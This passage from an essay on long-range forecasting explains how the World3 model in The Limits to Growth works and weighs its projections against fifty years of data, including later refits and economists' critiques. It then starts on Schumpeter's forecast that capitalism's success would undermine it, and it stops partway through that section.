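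## The Limits to Growth in 1972: how the World3 model works and what it projected

Kahn and Wiener assumed continued economic growth in all eight variations of their standard world. Five years later, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues asked in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) how long growth could last on a planet with a fixed amount of land and minerals and a limited capacity to absorb waste. Their computer model, World3, simulated the world from 1900 to 2100. In the simulations, unless people deliberately limited growth, population and industry rose beyond what the planet could support and then fell steeply before 2100.

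The study began with the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, business people and officials that the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei brought together in 1968. In 1970 Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed them a simpler world model of his own. The Club then arranged a fuller study at MIT, funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. Dennis Meadows directed a team of seventeen, including the book's other three authors, Donella Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The book sold millions of copies in 30 languages, according to Turner's *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), a paper for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

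*The Limits to Growth* concluded that if existing growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result was a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity. It also concluded that people could instead bring about a stable world that met everyone's basic material needs, and that the sooner they started, the better their chances would be.

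### Stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays

World3 uses *system dynamics*, Forrester's method for simulating quantities that affect one another. A *stock* is the amount of something that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a bath. A *flow* is the amount that enters or leaves in a given period, like the water from the tap or down the drain. Every stock follows the same rule: next year's stock is this year's stock plus what flows in and minus what flows out. For industrial capital, meaning factories, machines and trucks, this is

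$$K_{t+1} = K_t + I_t - D_t$$

Here *K* is the stock of capital in year *t*, *I* is the investment that adds to it and *D* is depreciation, the capital that wears out or becomes obsolete.

A *feedback loop* exists when a stock influences its own flows. In a positive loop, an increase leads to a further increase. More factories produce more output, people invest part of that output in more factories, and the stock grows exponentially, like savings that earn compound interest. In a negative loop, a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. Depreciation is a negative loop, because the more machines there are, the more wear out each year.

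Population has a similar pair of loops, with births in place of investment and deaths in place of depreciation. When Meadows and colleagues wrote, the positive loops were much stronger than the negative ones. Industrial output was growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in 10 years, and population by 2.1 per cent, which doubles it in 33.

A *delay* is the time between a cause and its effect. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take twenty years to make people ill.

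### The five parts of World3

About a hundred causal links connect population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

Food, health services and pollution determine how long people in the model live. The number of births depends on people's health, how well birth control works and how many children people want. Meadows and colleagues found that people in richer countries generally had fewer children. So in World3, when industrial output per head rises, people want fewer children a generation or two later.

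Industrial capital produces consumer goods and the equipment for everything else. Some output goes into new factories, some into schools and hospitals, and some into tractors, irrigation and fertiliser. When food runs short, people in the model shift capital into farming, which leaves less for industry.

Food production depends on the area of farmland and the yield per hectare. The Limits to Growth put the world's potential farmland at no more than 3.2 billion hectares and estimated that people already cultivated about half of it, the better land. Growing cities and soil erosion take some of this land away.

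World3 combines all minerals and fossil fuels into a single stock, which in 1970 is large enough to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Resource use per person rises with income, steeply at first and then more slowly, as American use of steel and copper had done. In 1970 an average American used about seven times as many resources as the world average.

Pollution in World3 means long-lasting substances that spread around the globe, such as lead, mercury and some pesticides. It shortens lives and reduces harvests. Meadows and colleagues knew least about this part of the model. Their "best guess" was that ten times the pollution of 1970 would hardly affect life expectancy and that a hundred times would affect it greatly. They tried several other curves relating pollution to life expectancy, and the model still behaved in much the same way.

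The model has no countries, trade, wars or governments. It also has no general variable for technological progress, so the team had to add each new technology by changing the relevant numbers.

### From growing industry to falling population

In the *standard run*, the simulation that assumes no major change in past behaviour, the decline starts with resources. Growing industry uses them up, and companies have to turn to poorer ores and less accessible deposits. Turner reports that extraction in the model needs 5 per cent of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone, because better technology makes up for poorer ores. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter of the resources are left. The team based this curve on data such as the cost of exploring for oil in the United States.

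A simplified example shows how this stops growth. Suppose there are 100 units of industrial capital, and 7 wear out each year. Each unit not used for extraction produces a third of a unit of output a year, and people invest 30 per cent of that output in new capital.

| Share of capital used for extraction | Output | Investment | Depreciation | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.7 | 9.5 | 7 | +2.5 |
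| 30% | 23.3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 4 | 7 | −3 |

With these numbers, industry stops growing when extraction takes 30 per cent of its capital, well before the resources run out. After that, investment no longer replaces what wears out, so the stock of capital shrinks.

Food and health care per person then fall, because farms and hospitals have come to depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, equipment and energy. Population keeps rising for a while because many young people have yet to have children, so more people share a shrinking output. Eventually hunger and poor health care push the death rate above the birth rate, and population falls.

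### Why growth overshoots instead of levelling off

A population that approaches a limit can slow gradually and settle below it. It can also go past the limit and fall back, perhaps several times. Or it can go past it and destroy part of what it lives on, as deer and goats do when they overgraze their range. Meadows and colleagues called this last pattern *overshoot and collapse*.

For growth to level off smoothly, people have to feel the effects of a limit early and respond quickly. Delays prevent this, and they do most harm when growth is fast. Suppose factories release a pollutant whose effects take ten years to appear. If the amount released grows by 7 per cent a year, it will have nearly doubled by the time anyone notices the damage, compared with a rise of only about 10 per cent if it grows by 1 per cent a year. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving, where a driver who goes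 too fast will sooner or later crash because the car takes time to respond.

Damage continues for a while after its cause stops. The team simulated what would happen if farmers began to cut their use of the insecticide DDT in 1970 and reached zero in 2000. The amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Human populations respond even more slowly. They can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having fewer than two children on average.

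Resource costs in World3 also rise too late to be much warning, because extraction stays cheap until about half the stock is gone. By then industry is large and growing fast. The book illustrates the danger with a water lily that doubles in size every day and covers a pond in 30 days, which means it covers only half the pond on day 29.

Delays are enough to make population and industry go past their limits, but they fall so far afterwards because they have also reduced the limits themselves. Used-up minerals do not grow back, and eroded soil recovers slowly. Turner notes that the size of a collapse in the model depends on how fast a damaged resource recovers compared with how fast people degrade it.

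### The standard run and its alternatives

The standard run matches the broad history of 1900 to 1970. Population rises from 1.6 to 3.5 billion, and about 95 per cent of the resources are still in the ground in 1970. The run keeps the relationships between the parts of the model constant, while the computer recalculates the growth rates year by year.

The book's graphs have a deliberately vague time axis, so later writers date the turning points slightly differently. In her Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), Branderhorst dates the end of rising living standards to around 2020 and the start of collapse to around 2030. Turner places the collapse around the middle of the 21st century. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), a summary of her thesis, Branderhorst explains that collapse means later generations would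 be significantly worse off than earlier ones, not that humans would go extinct.

Meadows and colleagues then doubled the stock of resources, in case they had assumed too few. Industry grew for longer and released so much pollution that harvests fell and the death rate rose abruptly. The extra growth also used up most of the added resources.

Next they introduced new technologies one after another, all starting in 1975:

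1. Recycling cut the resources needed for each unit of output to a quarter, on top of the doubled stock. Pollution still ended growth.
2. Pollution per unit of output also fell to a quarter. Population and industry grew until farmland ran out, and food shortages followed.
3. Farm yields doubled as well. Average industrial output per person briefly came close to the American level of 1970, but total output grew about fourfold, which cancelled out the pollution controls.
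4. Perfect birth control replaced the higher yields. The food crisis came about twenty years later than without it.
5. All these technologies together led to soil erosion, resource depletion and a pollution crisis at about the same time, still before 2100.

Turner calls the fifth simulation "comprehensive technology". Growth overtakes the improvements because each policy in the list makes a one-time improvement, while output keeps compounding. At 7 per cent a year, output quadruples in about 20 years, enough to cancel a fourfold cut in pollution per unit. If engineers kept reducing pollution per unit by a few per cent every year, the result could be quite different, and economists have made this objection ever since.

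A later version of the model shows how much the projections depend on such assumptions. According to the Club of Rome article, innovation prevents outright collapse in the 2004 edition's comprehensive technology scenario, but living standards still decline moderately because the technology costs so much that too little is left for farming, health and education.

To avoid collapse in the 1972 model, the team had to restrain both population and industrial capital. Holding only population constant from 1975 did not prevent collapse, because industry grew even faster and exhausted the resources. In the "stabilized world", couples want two children and have perfect birth control, and society keeps industrial output per person at about its 1975 level. People also recycle, control pollution, protect the soil, build longer-lasting equipment and spend more on services than on goods.

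When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, population and pollution rose much higher. During the 25-year delay, people used about as many resources as they would have in 125 years under the earlier start.

| Simulation | Main changes | What ends growth | Approximate timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | None | Resource depletion | Growth stops about 2020, decline begins about 2030 |
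| Doubled resources | Twice the resource stock | Pollution and food shortage | Before 2100, or by about 2040 in the 2004 version |
| Comprehensive technology | More resources, recycling, pollution control, higher yields, birth control | Food, resource and pollution crises together | Late twenty-first century |
| Stabilized world | Technology, two-child families and limits on industrial growth | Deliberate choice | No collapse by 2100 |

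### How long would the copper last?

*The Limits to Growth* includes a table of 19 minerals and fuels that gives three lifetimes for each. This table is probably the source of the common claim that the book predicted the world would run out of metals by 2000.

The first lifetime is the number of years that known reserves would last if people kept using them at the current rate. For copper it was 36 years. The second allows for growing use. If use grows at a rate *r*, then after *T* years people will have used (e^(rT) − 1)/r times the current yearly amount. The reserves run out when this equals *s*, the number of years they would last at current use. Solving for *T* gives

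$$T = \frac{\ln(rs + 1)}{r}$$

Copper use was growing by 4.6 per cent a year, so

$$T = \frac{\ln(0.046 \times 36 + 1)}{0.046} \approx 21 \text{ years}$$

The third lifetime assumes that the real reserves are five times the known ones. Replacing 36 with 180 gives 48 years. Both results match the book's table. Five times as much copper lasts only a little over twice as long, because most of the use comes in the final years.

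Counting from 1970, copper would run out in 1991 on the second measure and in 2018 on the third. Ten of the 19 resources, including oil, would run out before 2000 on the second measure, but only gold would on the third, in 1999. A critic who quotes the second set of dates as the book's forecast leaves out the third set, which is in the next column.

Neither set was a forecast of when the mines would be empty. *Reserves* are deposits that companies have found, or expect to find soon, and can extract profitably with current methods, so they usually grow as companies explore and technology improves. Meadows and colleagues warned that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors, such as ore grades, mining technology and substitutes. They concluded that most of the important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years, around 2070.

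Turner is right that The Limits to Growth did not predict that resources would run out, or that the world system would collapse, by 2000. He found this false claim in newspapers, educational material and even peer-reviewed journals. But the book contributed to the misunderstanding. It stated that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth", and a reader could easily miss the condition at the end. It also quoted a US government report that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century even at higher prices.

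The same formula helps explain why doubling the resources changed so little in World3. The model started in 1970 with 250 years' supply, and extraction costs rise steeply once about half of it is gone. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, people will have used 125 years' supply in 45 years, or by about 2015. With twice the stock, they reach the halfway point after using 250 years' supply, which takes 60 years, so doubling the resources gains only about 15 years. If use grew by 1 per cent a year, doubling them would gain about 44 years. The argument in The Limits to Growth therefore depends heavily on continued rapid growth in resource use.

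### What the authors claimed

Meadows and colleagues wanted to find the world's *behaviour mode*, meaning whether growth would level off, oscillate or end in collapse. They compared this to predicting the path of a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can predict that it will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go takes exact information about the throw and the wind. They said their graphs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word" and left out the vertical scales to discourage readers from looking up values.

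The World3 modellers trusted the downward part of the curves least. The model assumes that people go on choosing family sizes, goods and food much as they did while the economy was growing. The modellers expected people to behave very differently in a collapse but could not guess how, so they claimed validity for each simulation only up to the point where growth ends.

By the first section's definitions, each simulation is a projection. But The Limits to Growth also makes a conditional forecast that, without a major change in the existing system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", meaning by around 2072. The authors' disclaimers about exact dates do not cover this claim. They were confident of it because they believed they had chosen optimistic figures wherever they were in doubt, and had left out wars and epidemics that might end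 growth sooner.

The forecast will be hard to score even then, because the authors did not say how large a change would count as "major". They also hoped that events would prove the warning unnecessary. The Club of Rome's executive committee wrote in the book's commentary that the aim was to give people a chance to change course and prevent the crises. If people did so, the forecast would be self-defeating.

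A few statements in The Limits to Growth are ordinary forecasts. The book predicted about 7 billion people in 2000 unless death rates rose sharply, which was about 0.9 billion too many and less accurate than Kahn and Wiener's 6.4 billion. It also said, correctly, that population could not level off before 2000 even if fertility fell as fast as anyone hoped.

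## The World3 projections against fifty years of data

*The Limits to Growth* set a deadline of about 2072 for the end of growth, and by 2026 more than half the time between its publication and that date had passed. Three studies have compared World3's simulations with what happened after 1970. All three found that growth in the model has so far been much like growth in the world, but they differ on which simulation comes closest, and therefore on what might end growth.

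### Turner's thirty years of data

Turner compared the 1972 simulations with data for 1970 to 2000. He left out earlier years because the modellers had used them to calibrate World3, so a match there would prove little. He tested the standard run, comprehensive technology and stabilized world scenarios, but not the run with doubled resources.

Some of the model's eight variables, such as population, are easy to measure, but for others Turner needed a proxy, a measurable stand-in. "Services" in World3 means health and education, so he used literacy and electricity consumption. For resources, he assumed that metals would never run short and counted only fossil fuels, with a low and a high estimate of the original amount. For pollution, he used the amount by which atmospheric carbon dioxide exceeded 300 parts per million, roughly the level in 1900.

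The table gives the percentage gap between each simulation and the data in 2000. A plus sign means the simulation was too high. Turner regarded gaps of up to 20 per cent as within the uncertainty of the data and the model.

| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
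| Services per head | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Food per head | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per head | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run is clearly the closest to the data. Its population figure for 2000 was much more accurate than the 7 billion the book gave in its text. But the population match depends on overestimates of both births and deaths, which cancel out.

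Turner also compared how fast each variable was changing in 2000, allowing a gap of 50 per cent between the model and the data. The standard run did worse on this test, missing by 70 per cent on the death rate, 80 per cent on pollution and between 80 and 415 per cent on resources. It also missed on some of the services data. Turner still called the comparison "well within uncertainty bounds of nearly all the data", for trends as well as levels. That is too generous, especially as resources and pollution are the parts of the model that bring growth to an end.

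The two simulations that fit the data less well than the standard run assumed sweeping changes from 1975, which hardly anyone thinks the world made. Their worse fit is some evidence that World3 responds sensibly to its assumptions, but it is little evidence about whether the standard run's later collapse will happen.

### Four scenarios that had hardly separated

Branderhorst published her thesis research in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. She used the 2004 version of World3 and data ending between 2015 and 2020. She added the doubled-resources scenario and two variables, human welfare and the *ecological footprint*, an estimate of people's total demand on nature. For each variable, she counted the scenario closest to the data, and if several were about equally close, she counted them all.

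| | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times closest | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Gap in population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Gap in food per head | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Gap in industrial output per head (two proxies) | −11%, +3% | −7%, +13% | −6%, +13% | −9%, +2% |
| Gap in human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |

In Gaya Herrington's comparison, the doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology scenarios fit the data best, but the scenarios mostly differ by a few percentage points, and her allowance for uncertainty was 20. She wrote in a summary for the Club of Rome that she could not separate these two because they diverge mainly after 2020. The doubled-resources scenario ends in collapse and the comprehensive-technology scenario in a moderate decline.

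The most revealing result is about food, and the count hides it. Branderhorst measured the gap in the rate of change over the last five years of data as

$$\frac{\text{change in the model} - \text{change in the data}}{\text{change in the data}}$$

The measure is −100 per cent if the model is flat while the real figure rises, and lower still if the model falls. For food per head the four scenarios scored between −193 and −342 per cent, because food per head was already falling in all of them while it was still growing in the world. Under her rules this result was inconclusive, since no scenario was close enough to count as the best fit. It would be fairer to call it a miss for all four, on one of the few variables that had already peaked in the model.

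Industrial output provides weaker evidence of the same kind. In the standard run, output per head had almost stopped growing by the end of her data, but actual output had not. This is a reason to prefer the scenarios in which growth lasts longer.

### Why the two studies disagree

Turner did not test the scenario with doubled resources, so he could not have found that it fitted best. The two studies also used different versions of the model. The modellers had adjusted the 2004 version to data up to 1990. In that version, the stabilized world's policies start in 2002 instead of 1975, so that scenario had much less time to diverge from the others.

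The model version is only part of the explanation. In her thesis Branderhorst repeated the comparison with the 1972 version, and the standard run still lost the lead it had held in Turner's last update:

| Times closest, 1972 version | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's count, 2014 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst's count, 2019 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

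Newer data and different proxies must account for this change. But counting how often each scenario fits best is a crude way to compare them, because it ignores the size of the errors. In the 2019 comparison, the scenario that most often fit best overestimated food per head by 67 per cent and industrial output per head by 66 to 107 per cent. The standard run was within 12 per cent on both. A reader who judges by the size of the errors could reasonably say that Turner's result still held for the 1972 model.

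The choice of proxy matters most for pollution. Branderhorst used both carbon dioxide and discarded plastic. The standard run was 64 per cent too high when measured against carbon dioxide and 20 per cent too low when measured against plastic, so it is unclear from these data whether the model overestimates or underestimates pollution.

Her treatment of resources looks mistaken. She reports that the standard run and the doubled-resources run have the same curve for the fraction of resources remaining, because both start at 1 in 1900. But curves that start at the same point can diverge. If people use 30 units, 70 per cent of a stock of 100 remains, compared with 85 per cent of a stock of 200. The two scenarios differ in the size of the stock, so this variable should have been the best one for telling them apart.

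Turner supervised the thesis, and Branderhorst reused his measures of fit and his fossil fuel estimates, so the second study isn't a fully independent check on the first. She also has ties to the Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. According to a notice of the article, she was an adviser to the Club and a director at the accounting firm KPMG. By the time *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) appeared, she belonged to the Club's Transformational Economics Commission. In her journal article, she declared that she had no conflict of interest.

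These ties probably did not affect her result, since she had expected the standard run to fit best and reported that it did not, and most of her data are public. The ties are more of a reason to be careful with her interpretation. She concluded that the chance of reaching a stable world is "closing fast", but that conclusion comes from the model, and the data could not yet distinguish between its scenarios.

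### Refitting 35 parameters to eight series

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues looked for the parameter values that make World3 fit the data best. Their program started from the doubled-resources run of the 2004 model. It varied 35 parameters one at a time and kept the changes that most reduced the total gap between the model and eight data series, most of them covering 50 years.

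The total error was 18 per cent lower than the standard run's. The fit improved for five series, including industrial output and pollution, but worsened for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. The refitted model still overshoots and collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run down. Food and population peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run. Industrial output also peaks higher, but slightly earlier. Pollution shifts the most, peaking about 50 years later.

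Nebel and colleagues also scored the older scenarios and found the standard run slightly closer to the data than the doubled-resources scenario, with total errors of 0.332 and 0.347. Branderhorst had ranked them in the opposite order using the same version of the model. The two studies differ mainly in how they scored the scenarios. Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates instead of levels for five of the eight series, and they gave more weight to the variables with better data. If the ranking depends on choices like these, neither scenario fits the data much better than the other.

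Some of the refitted numbers are hard to believe:

| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Time to develop land for cities and industry | 10 years | about 6 months |
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15 years |
| Original stock of resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |

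A labour force cannot be larger than the population it comes from. The listed starting value for the lifetime of industrial capital, two years, is also odd. A unit of capital in World3 produces about a third of a unit of output a year, so industry could never have grown if capital wore out in two years. The original model used 14 years, so the largest apparent change in the study is probably a mistake in the listed starting value.

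A program can arrive at such numbers because several parameters often have the same effect on the data. A population growing by 2 per cent a year could have births of 3.5 per cent and deaths of 1.5, or births of 4 per cent and deaths of 2, and the population series would be the same. With 35 adjustable parameters and eight smooth curves, many combinations fit about equally well. The data do not determine the size of the resource stock, for example, which affects whether resources or pollution ends growth in the model. When the search began from the doubled stock, it ended 30 per cent above the standard run's figure, and when it began from the standard stock, it ended slightly below that figure.

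Recht (2026), in *Limits to Simulated Growth*, recounts Forrester's case for computer models: they make every assumption explicit, and people can adjust the parameters until the model conforms to reality. Refitting shows that World3 can follow the data more closely and still overshoot, so the collapse does not depend on one particular set of parameter values. It cannot show that the equations are right, because every candidate in the search used the same equations, with the same finite stocks and delays. Nebel and colleagues themselves say that the fit holds only for the rising part of the curves and that nobody should rely on the date of the peak.

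### A good fit before the turning point is weak evidence

Suppose that one theory forecasts collapse (*C*) and a rival forecasts no collapse (*N*). After seeing data *D*, a reader should adjust the odds between them like this:

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid N)}$$

The last fraction compares how well each theory predicted the data. A test distinguishes well between the theories if this fraction is far from 1. If the data had an 80 per cent chance under the collapse theory and a 75 per cent chance under the other, someone who initially gave collapse a 50 per cent probability should raise it only to about 52 per cent.

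By 2000, neither of the mechanisms that cause collapse in World3 had started to matter. Turner estimated that 76 to 91 per cent of resources remained, well above the half at which extraction costs in the model start to climb. Pollution was two to three times its 1970 level, which in the model shortens lives by about 0.2 per cent. A version of World3 with unlimited minerals and harmless pollution would therefore have matched the data for 1970 to 2000 almost as well.

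Turner answers that World3's parts are so closely connected that a serious flaw in one would spread to the others and spoil the match. This argument has some force for the links that were active, such as those between income, food and births. But errors in a link that is not yet active cannot spread, and errors in active links can cancel out, as they did for births and deaths. Turner accepts that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good independent evidence about thresholds and damage.

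World3 has the least independent support for its assumption about how much harm pollution does. It assumes that pollution at 40 times its 1970 level shortens lives by 10 per cent. If pollution is measured by carbon dioxide, as in Turner's comparison, it was at roughly five times its 1970 level in 2025 and would reach 40 times at about 1,300 parts per million. Climate scientists expect severe harm long before that, and Branderhorst also thinks the model understates the damage. So even if World3 had the amount of pollution right, it could be badly wrong about when the damage comes.

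None of the three studies compared World3 with a naive baseline. Until the curves turn, a trend line is the obvious rival.

### The turning point is due about now

World3's standard run turns from growth to decline between about 2020 and 2030, so the 2020s are the first decade in which it clearly differs from a trend line.

Nebel and colleagues thought they could see the start of the downturn that World3 projects. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, had been falling since 2019, and the world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. But these were the years of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers conceded that World3 cannot reproduce such short events. The death rate has since fallen back, and by 2023 the index was above its 2019 level, though rising slowly.

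Industrial output and food supply show no lasting decline either. World industrial production fell in 2020, recovered the next year and was still growing faster than population in 2025. Farmers harvested about 3 billion tonnes of cereals in 2025, a record. The food supply was close to 3,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2022, although about 8 per cent of people were undernourished in 2024, slightly more than before the pandemic.

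Population is the most useful variable to watch, because its growth can end through either rising deaths or falling births. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, and women were having about 2.2 children on average, down from nearly five in 1970. In the 2004 version of the standard run, population peaks around 2030 because more people die. The United Nations expects a peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion, because people are having fewer children. In the mid-2020s births still outnumbered deaths by about two to one, so a peak by 2030 would require a very large rise in deaths. Turner's extrapolation, in which births and deaths would become equal around 2030, give or take a decade, also looks too early.

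Some writers say that the limits have already arrived. Tverberg (2026), in *Resource limits are leading to today's wars*, argues that having too many people for the available resources, above all energy, underlies today's wars, government debts and demands for political change. But wars and debts were also common when resources were cheap, so they are poor evidence for this cause. Several years of falling industrial output per head, together with a rising share of investment going into mines and wells, would be much better evidence.

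The standard run has not failed yet, since its decline is not due until about 2030. Turner put a noticeable rise in extraction effort at about the same date. If output per head is still rising in the mid-2030s, the run's timing will have been wrong. Defenders of the model could then turn to the doubled-resources run, in which industry grows for about 20 years longer. Randers, who co-wrote the book, had already moved in this direction by 2000. He argued that pollution would end growth before scarcity did, because fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed. His correction was reasonable, but it set aside the book's best-known result, the resource collapse.

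### The economists' objections

Economists attacked the model long before there were data to test it. Some of the attacks were careless. Turner traces two false claims, including the claim that every simulation ended in collapse, to a 1972 *New York Times* review by three economists. The better critics raised four objections.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, complained in 1973 that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies". People often quote this against World3, but his article dealt mainly with Forrester's simpler world model. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that they had used data to choose the model's numbers, even if they had not fitted its equations statistically, and that Nordhaus had missed the feedback between equations by judging them one by one. Their reply is fair about the quoted claim,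 which was an exaggeration, but Nordhaus was close to the truth about pollution damage, where the team was largely guessing.

**No prices and too little substitution.** Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen, both economists, argued that a scarce material becomes expensive, which leads people to use less of it, look for more and switch to something else. How much this helps depends on how easily other inputs can replace resources. In a common type of growth model, output varies with resource use raised to a small power, such as 0.1. Halving resource use then leaves

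$$0.5^{0.1} \approx 0.93$$

or 93 per cent of the original output. With no substitution at all, it would leave 50 per cent. Nordhaus used a model of the first type in 1992, when he responded to the team's first update, and found that limited land and resources would slow growth by only a fraction of a percentage point a year.

World3 is between these extremes. It treats resources as a single stock, which assumes that any mineral or fuel can replace any other, but it does not let people switch from that stock to sunlight or wind. The economists' formula has the opposite fault of implying that an economy with enough machines could run on almost no energy. The record on minerals so far supports the economists.

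Pollution is different, because nobody has to pay for the damage unless a government makes them. Solow expected governments to respond with regulation and higher taxes. They did so for some of the substances that worried the team in 1972, such as lead in petrol and DDT, but mostly not for carbon dioxide. Branderhorst cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including damage that users do not pay for, amount to 6.4 per cent of world output. The model's lack of prices is therefore a serious fault in the standard run, where minerals run short, but a much smaller one in the doubled-resources run.

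The best-known test of the argument about scarcity was a 1980 bet between the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich bet that a basket of five metals would cost more in 1990, after inflation, but the price fell and he paid. Many people took this as proof that *The Limits to Growth* was wrong. Branderhorst points out that nobody from the book's team took part, that World3 has no prices for separate metals, and that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. Simon's win is also consistent with World3's standard run, in which extraction costs were still low in 1990.

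In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex argued that the World3 team had underrated people's ability to invent their way around limits. The modellers replied that several of their simulations included very optimistic technology and still ended in decline. But the simulations in the 1972 book had only one-time improvements. In the modellers' comprehensive technology scenario of 2004, technology improves by up to 4 per cent a year, which is enough to avoid collapse. They thereby conceded much of the Sussex argument, and the remaining dispute is whether such rates are realistic. In that scenario, pollution is 10 per cent below its 2000 level by 2020, whereas the world's actual carbon dioxide emissions rose by more than a third over those years.

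The Sussex group also judged the model inadequate by the standards of linear modelling, in which effects are proportional to their causes. John Sterman, a system dynamics specialist at MIT, rightly answered that these were the wrong standards for a model built on feedback and delays.

**Sensitivity to assumptions.** In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh found that small changes to some parameters greatly altered the results. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) draws on their work to argue that the World3 team had to "tune" the model to get its published results, and that it presented a tool for exploring ideas as something more scientific. Turner later repeated Vermeulen and de Jongh's changes and confirmed that the model was sensitive to them, but it still overshot and collapsed. His result supports the general shape of the curves but not their dates.

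## Schumpeter and Bell: forecasts of how institutions would change

Because World3 produces numbers, researchers could compare its curves with fifty years of data. Joseph Schumpeter and Daniel Bell forecast who would run society and through which institutions, so a critic has to break their arguments into separate claims and find a measure for each.

### How success was supposed to kill capitalism

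In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter wrote that he did not think capitalism could survive. Unlike Marxists, who expected it to fail economically, he thought it could go on performing well and that this very success would destroy the institutions protecting it. He defined socialism as a system in which a central authority controls the means of production, whether or not the country is a democracy.

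Schumpeter's argument starts with the entrepreneur, who gets new things done, whether or not he invented them. He brings a new product to market, finds a new source of materials or reorganises an industry. This used to take rare qualities because lenders and customers distrusted novelty. Schumpeter thought those qualities were becoming less necessary, since teams of trained specialists in large firms were producing innovations to order and the public had come to take new goods for granted. He compared this to the change in generalship. Napoleon had to be present on his battlefields, but the modern commander was becoming an office worker who was not always hard to replace. The whole business class drew its profits and its new members from successful entrepreneurs, so he expected it to decline with them, as the knights had declined when warfare became mechanised.

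Schumpeter thought businessmen also needed protection because they were hopeless at politics. "The stock exchange is a poor substitute for the Holy Grail," he wrote. Aristocrats had governed on their behalf, most effectively in England, but capitalism had eroded the aristocracy along with the guilds and villages. Large firms then drove out small owners, who had had considerable influence in elections. The remaining owners were mostly shareholders, who he thought would not fight to defend a factory just because they held shares in it.

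Capitalism meanwhile supported its own critics. Schumpeter defined intellectuals as people who wield the spoken and written word without direct responsibility for practical affairs. Cheap newspapers gave them a mass audience, and businessmen could not silence them without crushing freedoms that business also relied on. Universities produced more graduates than there were suitable jobs, and the disappointed ones joined the critics. Intellectuals supplied the labour movement with theories and wrote politicians' speeches, until public policy became a serious obstacle to business.

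Finally, Schumpeter expected businessmen to lose their motive to save and invest. They had done so for their wives and children, but families were shrinking, and a man without heirs would plan only for his own lifetime. The state could then take over large firms that salaried managers already ran like government departments.

### A tendency with a century to run

Schumpeter insisted that he was not prophesying. He held that analysis could show only what would happen if existing tendencies continued and nothing else intervened, and that "inevitability" could never mean more than that. In a lecture in December 1949, nine days before he died, he added that a tendency might "stick" partway. He also remarked that in these matters a century is a "short run". In the terms used for the other cases, his forecast is a projection with no deadline, which makes it very hard to refute.

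But in his 1946 preface, Schumpeter wrote that new facts seemed to bear out his "diagnoses and prognoses" fully. Since he counted favourable events as confirmation, unfavourable events have to count against his prognoses.

He also made a forecast about Britain specific enough to score. The Labour government elected in 1945 had nationalised the coal mines, the railways and electricity. In 1949 Schumpeter expected socialism there to suffer a setback, but not a serious or prolonged one. He thought private enterprise would "regain some of the ground that it has lost but not very much". He was right for thirty years. The Conservatives sold off steel and much of road haulage in the 1950s and left most of the rest alone. After 1979 they sold the telephone, gas, electricity and water companies, and then the railways. Nationalised industries produced about a tenth of British output in 1979 and only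 around 2 per cent by the late 1990s.

Schumpeter expected no lasting reversal because he thought that when socialisation went badly, people would respond with more of it. He was wrong about this too, as British voters in the 1980s and most of eastern Europe after 1989 chose the opposite. A later essay on the book, also called *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, describes his forecasts of a march into socialism as "wide of the mark" and notes that people in the East were by then reading him for advice on returning to capitalism.

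### Which links held

Schumpeter's first claim, that capitalism would not collapse from economic failure, has held up well. He wrote after a decade of depression, when many economists expected stagnation, but he said there was no purely economic reason why capitalism should not have "another successful run", which it then had.

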